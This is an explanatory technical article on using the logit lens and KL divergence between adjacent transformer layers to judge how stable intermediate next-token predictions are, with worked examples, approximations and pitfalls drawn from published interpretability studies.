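# KL divergence between adjacent transformer layers as a measure of how stable intermediate predictions are

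## Reading a prediction from the middle of a transformer

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between adjacent transformer layers measures how much one layer of a language model changes the model's provisional prediction of the next word. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model's actual output comes only from the last layer, but a simple technique also turns the internal state after any earlier layer into a prediction, so researchers can compare the predictions before and after a layer. They often take a small difference as a sign that the prediction has become stable. Whether they are right depends on what these intermediate predictions are and where they come from.

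### From token to output

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Different models split the same text differently. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens*, a study of how to teach non-experts about the inside of language models, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". One of their example prompts is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model continues with "Rome". The rest of this section follows the position of the last token in that prompt, "of".

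The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). The vector at "of" initially holds little more than the fact that the token is "of". It then passes through the layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information only from the vectors at this position and earlier ones, which is how information about the Colosseum reaches "of". The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

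In the usual modern design both parts work on a normalised copy of the vector, and the model adds their results to the original. Let h_0 be the embedding and h_l the vector after layer l. The equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for one layer are then, with the index shifted by one:

a_l = Attention_l(norm(h_{l−1}))

m_l = MLP_l(norm(h_{l−1} + a_l))

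h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

The last line matters most here. A layer never replaces the vector, it only adds to it, so the vector after layer l is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some layer actively removes it. (Not every new model fits this picture. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) deals with a design that has several parallel streams, to which most existing interpretability tools do not directly transfer.)

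After the last layer, L, the model still has to get from a vector to a prediction. It normalises h_L once more. Older models do this with layer normalisation, which shifts the numbers to a mean of zero and scales them to a standard size; newer ones mostly leave out the shift. Either way the overall length of the vector drops out and what remains is essentially its direction. Next the model multiplies the result by a large matrix, the unembedding W_U, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

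p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the vocabulary has just two tokens and one token's logit is 2.2 higher than the other's, that token gets a probability of 90%.

All this happens at every position, not only at the end of the prompt. Lincroft and colleagues found in a workshop with philosophy students that this confuses newcomers. The model also predicts what follows "The" and "The Colosseum is". Any measurement of intermediate predictions therefore has a separate value for each layer at each position, and a single number for a layer is an average over many positions.

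### The logit lens

The technique for reading a prediction from an earlier layer goes back to a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. It consists of applying the model's own last steps too early:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

This is the logit lens, and p_l is the decoded distribution after layer l. At l = L it is the model's real output. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older transformer, had come up with essentially the same thing a few months before.)

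*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) shows that the final vector can be written as h_L = h_l + (everything that layers l+1 to L add), since every layer only adds to the stream. The logit lens sets the part in brackets to zero, so p_l is the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing, rather than the output that h_l will eventually lead to. This is useful for some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens because it examines how close the stream already is to a state that yields the answer directly, rather than what further processing would make of it.

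Published formulas differ in whether they include the final normalisation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) includes it, as above, while the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the logits as W_U h_l. The choice often makes little difference to which token has the highest probability, but it can greatly change the probabilities themselves. Without the normalisation, a longer vector widens all the gaps between logits, which makes the same ranking look far more confident.

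The model only ever uses W_U on the last layer's output, so nothing in the mathematics requires W_U to give a meaningful prediction from a vector at layer 12. nostalgebraist imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but multiplying a vector from a middle layer by W_U would produce nonsense.

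Two features of real transformers discourage layers from changing basis (the assignment of directions to meanings). The first is the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its input. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so keeping the same basis is very easy to learn, whereas a rotation requires an addition that cancels the old vector and replaces it with the rotated one. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights. Because of the squaring, many small changes are penalised less than one large one. A single step of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of size 0.1 add 0.1 in total. This pushes the model towards changing its input into its output gradually.

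Belrose and colleagues tested whether layers gradually improve the prediction in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. For each layer they compared the direction of its addition with the gradient, the direction in which the model's prediction error rises fastest. In every layer the two directions were more than 90 degrees apart at least 95% of the time, meaning that the layer moved the vector towards a lower error. The cosine between them would be −1 if the addition pointed directly opposite the gradient, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which is small though still far larger than chance would give. To a first approximation, then, nearly all of what a layer adds does not improve the prediction, and it may well serve another purpose. When they removed layers one at a time, only the loss of the first did serious damage, which fits the idea that the others make small edits to a shared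 representation.

Even so, layers only tend to share a basis. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the assumption that all layers use the same coordinates as the logit lens's main weakness, especially in early layers. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues addresses this by adding a trained affine map for each layer.

### Entropy and KL divergence

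A decoded distribution over 50,000 tokens is too large to inspect directly, and keeping only the top token discards most of the information. Two quantities from information theory help: entropy, which describes a single distribution, and KL divergence, which compares two.

The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ_i p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy measures how spread out the probability is across tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability and largest if all tokens are equally likely, so low entropy means a confident prediction. Entropy computed with the natural logarithm, ln, is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

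The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) )

Suppose someone expects tokens to appear with the probabilities in q, but they actually appear with those in p. The KL divergence is how much more surprised this person will be, on average, than someone who knows p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "Rome" and "Paris". An early layer gives each of them 0.5, and a later one gives "Rome" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.33. The KL divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. (The order matters; the other way round it is 0.51.)

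If a layer changes the prediction from 0.9 for "Paris" to 0.9 for "Rome", the entropy stays at 0.33 nats because it doesn't depend on which token is favored, only on how confident the prediction is. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 1.76 nats, so it detects the change.

Because the logarithm contains a ratio, the divergence grows without limit as the earlier distribution's probability for "Rome" goes to zero. At a probability of 0.001, it would be 5.9 nats. Large KL values typically come from tokens that are likely under the later distribution but had almost no probability under the earlier one.

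### GPT-2 in 2020

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, with part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as text. The first plots printed the top token for each layer and position. Those from early layers were generally wrong but often reasonable. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one of them was "oreceptor", and later layers arrived at the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" an intermediate layer had "million", and the model ended up with a comma, where the real text has "billion". (The predictions converge to the model's own output, in other words, and that can be wrong.) A second set of plots tracked the rank of the token that would finally win. By the middle layers it had usually climbed close to the top.

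To compare whole distributions, nostalgebraist then plotted the KL to the final layer, KL(p_L ‖ p_l), which is the divergence between the final output distribution and the distribution the lens decodes after layer l. After the first layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the output, 47 layers later, than like the input. It then moved towards the output much more smoothly, often getting close well before the last layer. The immediate loss of resemblance to the input puzzled nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input, late layers to resemble the output, and middle layers to change gradually from one to the other.

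GPT-2's design explains part of the puzzle. It uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to the bare embedding roughly returns the input token, with a probability near 1. The next token is rarely a repeat of the current one, so this distribution assigns almost no probability to the right continuations, which produces very large KL values, as in the example above. Some were far above 30, where nostalgebraist cut off the colour scale. A model with separate matrices need not start by predicting its input token. Elhage and colleagues argue that, with no layers in between, the best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and this would already be a rough prediction of the next token.

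Readers of the post suggested measuring from the input instead. When nostalgebraist did so, the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller, and some input tokens kept a fairly high rank for many layers. In the addendum reporting these results, nostalgebraist also withdrew the description of a path that jumps and then moves smoothly towards its goal, because KL divergence is not a distance.

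The post's author chose the word "lens" because it is one way of getting information out of the hidden state, and expected the state to hold other information that does not show up as scores over tokens. One of the test sentences supports this. It uses the word "plasma" in one sense and then starts to repeat itself with "Other times, when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word through the earlier layers in order to copy it, but for most of those layers the record did not show up in the decoded distributions.

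KL divergence to the final layer is still a standard tool. Csordás and colleagues computed it for Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and found that it starts to fall only around the middle of the network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) uses it to compare model designs, treating a low value as a sign that a layer's state is nearly "prediction-ready". A model with an added lookup memory had lower values than one without, most clearly in the early layers.

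Such a curve records how far each layer's prediction is from the final output, so it can miss changes from one layer to the next. Suppose the final output is an even split between "Rome" and "Paris", layer 20 gives "Paris" 0.9, and layer 21 gives "Rome" 0.9. Both layers are 0.51 nats from the final output, so the curve is flat between them even though layer 21 reversed the prediction. The KL divergence between the two layers, KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l), is 1.76 nats. It measures how much layer l+1 changed the prediction, without reference to the final output.

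## What the divergence between two neighbouring layers measures

At a single token position, let p_l be the decoded distribution after layer l and p_{l+1} the one after the next layer. Adjacent-layer KL is

KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) = Σ_i p_{l+1}(i) ln( p_{l+1}(i) / p_l(i) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, with each token's term weighted by the probability the later layer gives it, and the result is in nats. A model with 32 layers gives 31 of these values at every position, or 32 counting the step from the embedding to the first layer.

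*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a sampling method for improving a model's answers without further training, uses the same definition. It treats the divergence as the change in "logit-lens belief" from one layer to the next and counts a prediction as stable after a given layer if no later divergence exceeds a small threshold.

Nothing forces this order on anyone. The reverse, KL(p_l ‖ p_{l+1}), takes its weights from the earlier layer. Adjacent-layer KL becomes large when a layer promotes a token that the previous distribution had almost excluded, whereas the reverse becomes large when a layer almost excludes a token that was likely before. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), a proposal for models whose middle layers are narrower than the others, avoids the choice by averaging the two directions:

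KL_sym = ½ KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) + ½ KL(p_l ‖ p_{l+1})

(Statisticians also use the plain sum, the Jeffreys divergence, so numbers from two papers can differ by a factor of two for no deeper reason.)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric too, but it compares each distribution with their average m = ½(p_l + p_{l+1}):

JSD = ½ KL(p_{l+1} ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_l ‖ m)

Since m(i) is at least half of p_l(i) and at least half of p_{l+1}(i), no ratio inside a logarithm can exceed 2. JSD is therefore at most ln 2 (about 0.69 nats, or one bit), however improbable a token was at the earlier layer. *SAKED* (Li, Kong et al., 2026) uses 1 − JSD between neighbouring layers as a "Cross-Layer Stability Score" for models that describe images, and interprets a low JSD as a stable flow of knowledge.

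JSD's upper bound can matter in practice. *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025) tried both KL and JSD for detecting hallucinations, comparing differently worded versions of one question rather than neighbouring layers. KL was high in the intermediate layers whether or not the model hallucinated, and the final method uses JSD.

### Two steps over three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. One layer changes their probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). Another layer changes them from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33).

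| | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) → (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) → (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, later against earlier | 0.60 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| KL, earlier against later | 1.30 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Average of both directions | 0.95 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| JSD | 0.18 nats | 0.00007 nats |
| Top token | stays the same | changes |

In the large step, the first token contributes 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.5), or 0.66 nats, to adjacent-layer KL, and the other two together subtract 0.06. In the reverse direction, the first token contributes −0.34, and the two tokens that the layer has nearly eliminated contribute 0.90 and 0.74, because this direction weights them by their old probabilities. The totals are 0.60 and 1.30 nats, so the same step is more than twice as large in the reverse direction.

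The KL of the small step is about 2,000 times lower, but only the small step changes the top token. Using low KL as a sign that the top token is stable would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

Two adjacent layers must have the same top token if the KL between them is small enough relative to that token's lead. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that attend to only a selection of the earlier tokens, proves this for any two predictions. For layers, let m now be the lead of the later layer's top token over its runner-up. If KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) is below m²/2, both layers have the same top token. With a lead of 0.5, this guarantee requires a KL below 0.125 nats, and with a lead of 0.1, it requires one below 0.005. In the small step above, the lead is 0.01, so the KL would have to be below 0.00005, and it is six times that.

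The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the large step, the top token stays the same even though the divergence is 0.60 nats, above the limit of 0.47.

### The final layer as the point of comparison

KL to the final layer, KL(p_L ‖ p_l), resembles KL between adjacent layers, and papers often plot it under the same label, "logit lens KL". *Lngram* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare a model with an added lookup memory to one without. At layer 1 the model with the memory is further from its final output than the other model is, but its KL then falls faster and stays lower across most middle and later layers, which is evidence about how early the model gets near its final output.

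It would be natural to assume that the drop in such a curve from one layer to the next equals the adjacent-layer KL. It doesn't. Subtracting the two values gives

KL(p_L ‖ p_l) − KL(p_L ‖ p_{l+1}) = Σ_i p_L(i) ln( p_{l+1}(i) / p_l(i) )

The drop in KL divergence from the final output p_L averages the same log-ratio as adjacent-layer KL, log(p_{l+1}/p_l), but weights it by p_L instead of p_{l+1}. The drop is negative whenever a layer moves the prediction away from the final output, while adjacent-layer KL is never negative. The two coincide only at the last step, where p_{l+1} is p_L.

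Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which two distributions have the same top token. It, too, is usually measured against the final output. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) measured both this agreement and KL to the final layer in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. It used a tuned lens to read the layers of the ESM2 models on 40 protein sequences, and found that KL fell slowly with depth while agreement with the final prediction rose. The paper concludes that the top prediction becomes increasingly stable and that later layers mainly adjust confidence.

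In the larger ESM2 models, though, agreement with the output rose most in the final layers, so many positions were still changing their top token there. Agreement with the output is also a poor measure of how much predictions change between neighbouring layers. If agreement is 40% after layer 20 and 40% after layer 21, layer 21 may have changed nothing, or it may have changed the top token at every position.

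### Small changes: half a variance

For small steps, adjacent-layer KL has a simple approximation, which also shows which changes count. Let δ_i be the amount by which the layer changes the logit of token i. From the softmax formula,

p_{l+1}(i) = p_l(i) e^{δ_i} / Z, where Z = Σ_j p_l(j) e^{δ_j}

The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then δ_i − ln Z, and inserting it into the definition gives

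KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) = (mean of δ under p_{l+1}) − ln Z

Now let the δ_i be small, and write μ and V for their mean and variance under p_l. Expanding the exponentials to second order gives ln Z ≈ μ + V/2. The mean under p_{l+1} is about μ + V, because the layer has shifted probability towards the tokens with the larger δ_i. The difference is

KL(p_{l+1} ‖ p_l) ≈ V/2

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. The reverse direction gives ln Z − μ, which is also about V/2. For small steps the order therefore stops mattering, and JSD comes to roughly a quarter of the KL.

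Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, rewrites the variance as a sum over pairs of tokens:

V = Σ_{i<j} p(i) p(j) (δ_i − δ_j)²

Each pair of tokens counts in proportion to the product of their probabilities. In Xu's example, a model might split its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". If one token's logit rises by ε and the other's falls by ε, the KL is about ε²/2. If the logits of two very improbable tokens change by the same amounts, the KL is practically zero.

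Improbable tokens have to change a lot to affect the divergence noticeably. Suppose 40,000 tokens share 0.1% of the probability, and a layer raises the logits of half of them by 1 and lowers those of the other half by 1 (with equal probability in each half). The adjacent-layer KL is about 0.0006 nats. If the layer instead changes only the logits of "cup" by +1 and "glass" by −1, the KL is 0.33 nats, about 500 times as much.

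This holds only if the improbable tokens stay improbable. When a token rises from 0.001 to 0.9, δ is large, the approximation no longer applies, and the exact KL is several nats. The approximation is accurate for the small step in the table but fails for the large one, where it gives 1.98 nats against true values of 0.60 and 1.30.

### How small steps add up

For small changes in the logits, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so spreading a change over more layers lowers both the KL per layer and the total. If n layers share a small change equally, the KL of each step is about 1/n² of the KL for the whole change, and the steps add up to about 1/n of it. A model with twice as many layers would therefore show about a quarter of the KL per layer for the same overall change, and a plot that skips every other layer would show about four times as much KL per step as one that includes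 them all. This makes it risky to compare raw values between models of different depth.

To see how far a prediction can drift, one needs a measure that does add up. Total variation is such a measure:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p(i) − q(i)|

This is the share of the probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It obeys the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points never exceeds the length of a route through other points. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL:

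TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 )

(KL must be in nats here. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026), which measures it in bits, has an extra factor of ln 2 under the root.)

A step of 0.0005 nats can move at most 1.6% of the probability, so 32 such steps can move up to about half of it. Two tokens are enough to come close to this limit: 32 steps of 0.0005 nats each can take "Rome" from 26% to 74%, which reverses the prediction. The 32 values sum to only 0.016 nats, but the KL divergence between the first and the last distribution is 0.51 nats.

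The KL divergence between two layers can exceed the sum of the divergences between the adjacent layers that separate them, because KL is not a distance and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The commenter Gurkenglas raised this objection, which led to the correction in *interpreting GPT*.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* treats a prediction as stable if the divergence at every later step stays under the threshold, arguing that the prediction and its entropy then change negligibly. Because small changes can add up over many layers, this also requires an assumption about how many layers remain or how quickly the steps shrink.

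*Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind explicit. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many rounds, and measures KL between rounds instead of layers. One of its theorems assumes that this KL keeps falling, and on 16 prompts, with a threshold of 0.0005, the average did fall steadily during decoding. If the KL between layers started at 0.0005 nats and fell to a quarter with every further layer, the bound on the total variation would halve each time, and all remaining layers together could move no more than about 3% of the probability. A low KL is therefore much better evidence of stability when it is part of a decreasing series.

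### Stable predictions and stable representations

Some authors take a low divergence between layers as a sign that the model's internal representation, or its knowledge, has stabilised. Li and colleagues, for example, describe "knowledge" as stable based on the JSD between decoded distributions. But either the decoded distribution or the internal representation can change while the other stays nearly the same.

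A hidden state can change greatly without changing the decoded distribution. The simplest example is a change in its length, which grows with depth but is removed by the final normalisation. A layer can also write information that later layers will use but that, if decoded immediately, has almost no effect or only reorders improbable tokens. GPT-2's record of the word "plasma" was an example, since the word showed up in the decoded distributions only at the very end.

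In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can approach zero even when no linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. They start with a model whose unembedding vectors all have the same length and build a second one by reassigning those vectors among the tokens. They place each hidden state in the second model at the same angle to the vector of its top token as in the first. As the unembedding vectors grow longer, the hidden states stay fixed, but both models put nearly all the probability on the same top token, so the KL between them goes to zero.

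A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), gives an example in which the hidden states are equal, the unembeddings are not even linearly similar, and the KL is 0.002 nats in one direction and 0.0017 in the other. The theorem does not apply directly to layers, since the logit lens uses the same unembedding for all of them, but its mechanism does. Once a single token has almost all the probability, the part of the state that ranks the remaining 50,000 tokens can change freely with almost no effect on the KL.

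Similar states can also give quite different predictions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states:

cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = (h_l · h_{l+1}) / ( |h_l| |h_{l+1}| )

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls layers "idle" where this similarity exceeds 95%, on the grounds that they add little new information. At a similarity of 95%, however, the prediction can still change greatly, depending on the direction in which the state moves. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the common root-mean-square normalisation gives every state a length of 64 (apart from learned weights), so two states with a cosine of 0.95 are about 20 apart. If the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens differ by a vector of length 1, a move of 20 in that direction changes the gap between their logits by 20, which multiplies their odds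 by nearly 500 million. A move of the same length in a random direction would typically change the gap by only about 0.3.

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed the middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo hardly matters when judged by cosine similarity, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in performance was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

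In theory, the size of a change to the hidden state need not match its effect on the prediction, for two reasons. Some dimensions of the state have no influence on the prediction, so a layer can make large changes there without affecting it. Later layers can also amplify a tiny change.

Adjacent-layer KL usefully excludes changes that don't affect the decoded probabilities, but it can miss a layer's importance. A layer that prepares information for later layers may barely alter the current decoded distribution and still be indispensable.

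*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) supports this for models that combine attention with other kinds of sequence processing. In its Falcon model, the logit-lens KL of one component reached 32.0 at layer 30. Across components, however, logit-lens KL did not reliably identify which removals would hurt benchmark performance, while the size of the change in the hidden state was at least partly informative.

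Even when measured between logits, distance can mislead about how much a prediction has changed. *StateSwap* (2026) replaced hidden states in a model answering multiple-choice questions and compared the original output with the altered one. The cosine distance between the two sets of logits varied most widely for replacements in layers 13 to 15, but the average KL divergence between the probabilities was lowest for that range of layers.

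### Directions that barely move the logits

Xu tested the discrepancy directly at the final hidden state. The unembedding amplifies some directions of this state much more than others. Xu used a singular value decomposition to find these directions and order them from most to least amplified, then divided them into twenty equal bands, so the last band contains the least amplified 5%.

Xu ran ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1,536 128-token web documents. In 1,024 of these, Xu replaced the state's component in the bottom band with its average over the other 512. As a control, Xu did the same in random subspaces and scaled the resulting changes to equal length. Xu measured the effect on the prediction as the KL divergence of the original distribution from the altered one (the reverse of the order in adjacent-layer KL).

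The bottom-band changes moved the logits by only 0.09 to 0.29 times the squared distance of the random changes, but their effect on the prediction was several times larger in every model, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models. They replaced the top token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes.

The pair formula explains this. Along the weakly amplified directions, tokens across the whole vocabulary hardly differ, but the few leading candidates do, and KL depends on their differences. The excess shrank when Xu raised the softmax temperature (dividing all logits by a constant), which flattened the predictions so that more tokens had a noticeable probability. At a temperature of 8, the bottom-band changes had less effect than random ones.

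Individual documents varied a good deal around the averages. The bottom-band change had the larger effect in only 47 to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra prediction error.

These are also artificial changes at a single place, and Xu leaves open whether the pattern holds at earlier layers. But the states do vary along these directions in normal operation. After the two preceding layers, the bottom band contained on average 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance. Since the logit lens uses the same unembedding at every layer, a cosine similarity or a logit distance between neighbouring layers could miss changes along these directions that adjacent-layer KL would detect.

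### One word in two contexts

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that representations can become more similar while the predictions diverge. They compared two inputs at the same layer, rather than neighbouring layers. Both inputs contained the same word in different senses, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", and they took the measurements at the position of that word.

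Each model had 156 to 167 pairs of words with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 pairs in which one meaning had developed from the other (a mouse in the kitchen and a wireless mouse). This table gives the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, for the unrelated meanings. The values are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
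| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two senses are furthest apart in the middle of the network and then move closer together, but the KL between the two predictions rises throughout. In GPT-2 it averages 2.08 in the early layers, 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. For the larger models, Scott and colleagues report ranks on a scale from 0 to 1 because some KL values were not finite. These ranks also rise steadily, from 0.14 to 0.82 in Llama and from 0.14 to 0.89 in Qwen.

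Some of this rise is probably due to the study's design. They kept only pairs whose predictions differed by a KL of more than 0.5, so every pair differed clearly at the end. They also describe the lens as applying the unembedding directly to the hidden state, and don't mention a final normalisation. If they left it out, the growing length of the hidden states would have inflated the late KL values without changing the cosine.

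A second experiment does not depend on the lens. Scott and colleagues took the hidden state from one sentence, inserted it into the other at the same layer and ran the remaining layers. In GPT-2, after a swap in the early layers, 34% of the ten most probable tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. After a swap in the late layers, 96 to 97% matched, and in the larger models about 95% did. A high figure is expected near the end because few layers remain to undo the swap, but the result does show that the late states, though closer together by cosine, still contain the information the model uses to distinguish the two senses.

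### Choices that change the number

An adjacent-layer KL value means little without knowing how it was computed, including which normalisation was applied before the unembedding. Every layer has its own normalisation steps, but *TriLens* (2026) follows the standard logit lens and always uses the model's final one, so that all its measurements are in the same coordinates. The original logit lens post normalised the states but left out the learned scaling that follows.

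The divergence also depends on the lens. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens favours some tokens over others, relative to the final output, until the very end of the network. Part of the change between late layers can therefore come from this bias disappearing. A tuned lens largely avoids the bias, but it uses a different trained map at each layer, so the KL between neighbours also includes the difference between their maps.

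Another choice is which vocabulary tokens to include. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that label news as real or fake by answering A or B. It calculates confidence both over all tokens and over the two letters alone, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The study's large effects agree closely under both methods, but one small effect does not have a reliable sign. In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word rather than either letter.

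KL over the full vocabulary can differ greatly from KL over only the answer letters. If A and B have probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001 and a layer swaps them, the KL over the full vocabulary is 0.0018 nats. Restricted to the two letters, it is 1.76 nats, about a thousand times more. A safer way to save computation is to merge all remaining tokens into a single "other" category, since merging can lower the KL but never raise it.

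Rounding error limits how small a divergence can be reliably measured. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. When the prediction is spread over several tokens, rounding logits of that size in both layers produces a false KL of roughly 0.001 nats, which is more than the 0.0005 in the examples above. Xu ran all ten models in 32-bit precision, although the Llama and Qwen weights are stored in bfloat16.

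KL is also infinite if the earlier distribution gives zero probability to a token that is possible under the later one. In theory, softmax never returns exactly zero, but computers round extremely small probabilities down to zero. Using log probabilities from the start mostly prevents this. Scott and colleagues instead added a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, and some values in Llama's late layers were still not finite. Adding a constant of that size to the earlier probability also limits KL to about 23 nats, so the constant affects the average in layers with very large values.

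Summarising a layer with one number means combining thousands of positions, and the mean KL can be misleading. If 99 positions have a KL of 0.001 nats and one has 5.9, the mean is 0.06, which is sixty times the median and far from every individual value. Averaging the distributions before computing the KL is even worse, because opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a layer changes the prediction at one position from 0.9 "Rome" and 0.1 "Paris" to 0.1 "Rome" and 0.9 "Paris", and does the reverse at another. Each position has a KL of 1.76 nats, but the average distribution is an even split both before and after the layer, so its KL is zero.

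## How the divergence varies from the first layer to the last

The provisional prediction often changes a great deal from layer to layer up to about the middle of the network, then less, and then more again near the end. This pattern is rough, and some models depart from it. Three studies measured the change between neighbouring layers in some detail, but each used a different formula, which partly explains why their curves disagree.

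### Llama and Mistral on ordinary text

In *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to treat the network up to each layer as its own language model. Their detailed comparison covered 30 models with 32 layers each, the ten most downloaded from each of the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Most of these must be fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so similar curves within a family are less informative than agreement between 30 separately trained models would be. They ran the models on 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes each, from the Pile, a large collection of training text.

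They did not compute a KL divergence at each token and average the results. Instead they calculated how probable each layer makes a whole passage x, by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens that actually occur in it. The change from one layer to the next is

Δ(x) = log p_{l+1}(x) − log p_l(x)

and their estimate amounts to

KL ≈ ½ · (variance of Δ across the passages)

This is the "half a variance" approximation again, with the variance taken over passages instead of the vocabulary. It is symmetric, so the direction of the divergence doesn't matter. Dividing by the average length gives bits per byte, so models with different tokenizers can be compared.

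The estimate can miss changes that a token-by-token KL would detect. Suppose one layer gives 0.9 to a wrong token and the next gives 0.9 to a different wrong token, while the actual next token stays at 0.0001. The prediction has changed almost completely, but this position adds nothing to Δ. A variance is also unaffected by any gain that is the same for all passages. This matters because 10,000 passages are a tiny selection of possible text, and a later layer may well make all of them more probable. It would be harmless if the comparison covered all possible text, because two distributions that each sum to one can't differ by one being higher everywhere.

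The estimate can also become very large without a large change at any single token. The highest value that Kishino and colleagues list for an individual model is 22 bits per byte, or about 14,800 nats per passage. To produce that value, Δ, the later layer's gain, only has to vary across passages with a standard deviation of 172 nats, or 0.26 bits per byte. If such differences persist throughout a passage, the estimate per byte would double for passages twice as long.

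These numbers are therefore not comparable with thresholds such as 0.0005 nats per token. But Kishino and colleagues applied the same estimate to many other pairs of models, and this gives it a scale of its own:

| Pair | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base model | 0.40 |
| Model and its version compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.49 |
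| Two randomly chosen models | 2.2 |
| Neighbouring layers of one model | 3.0 |

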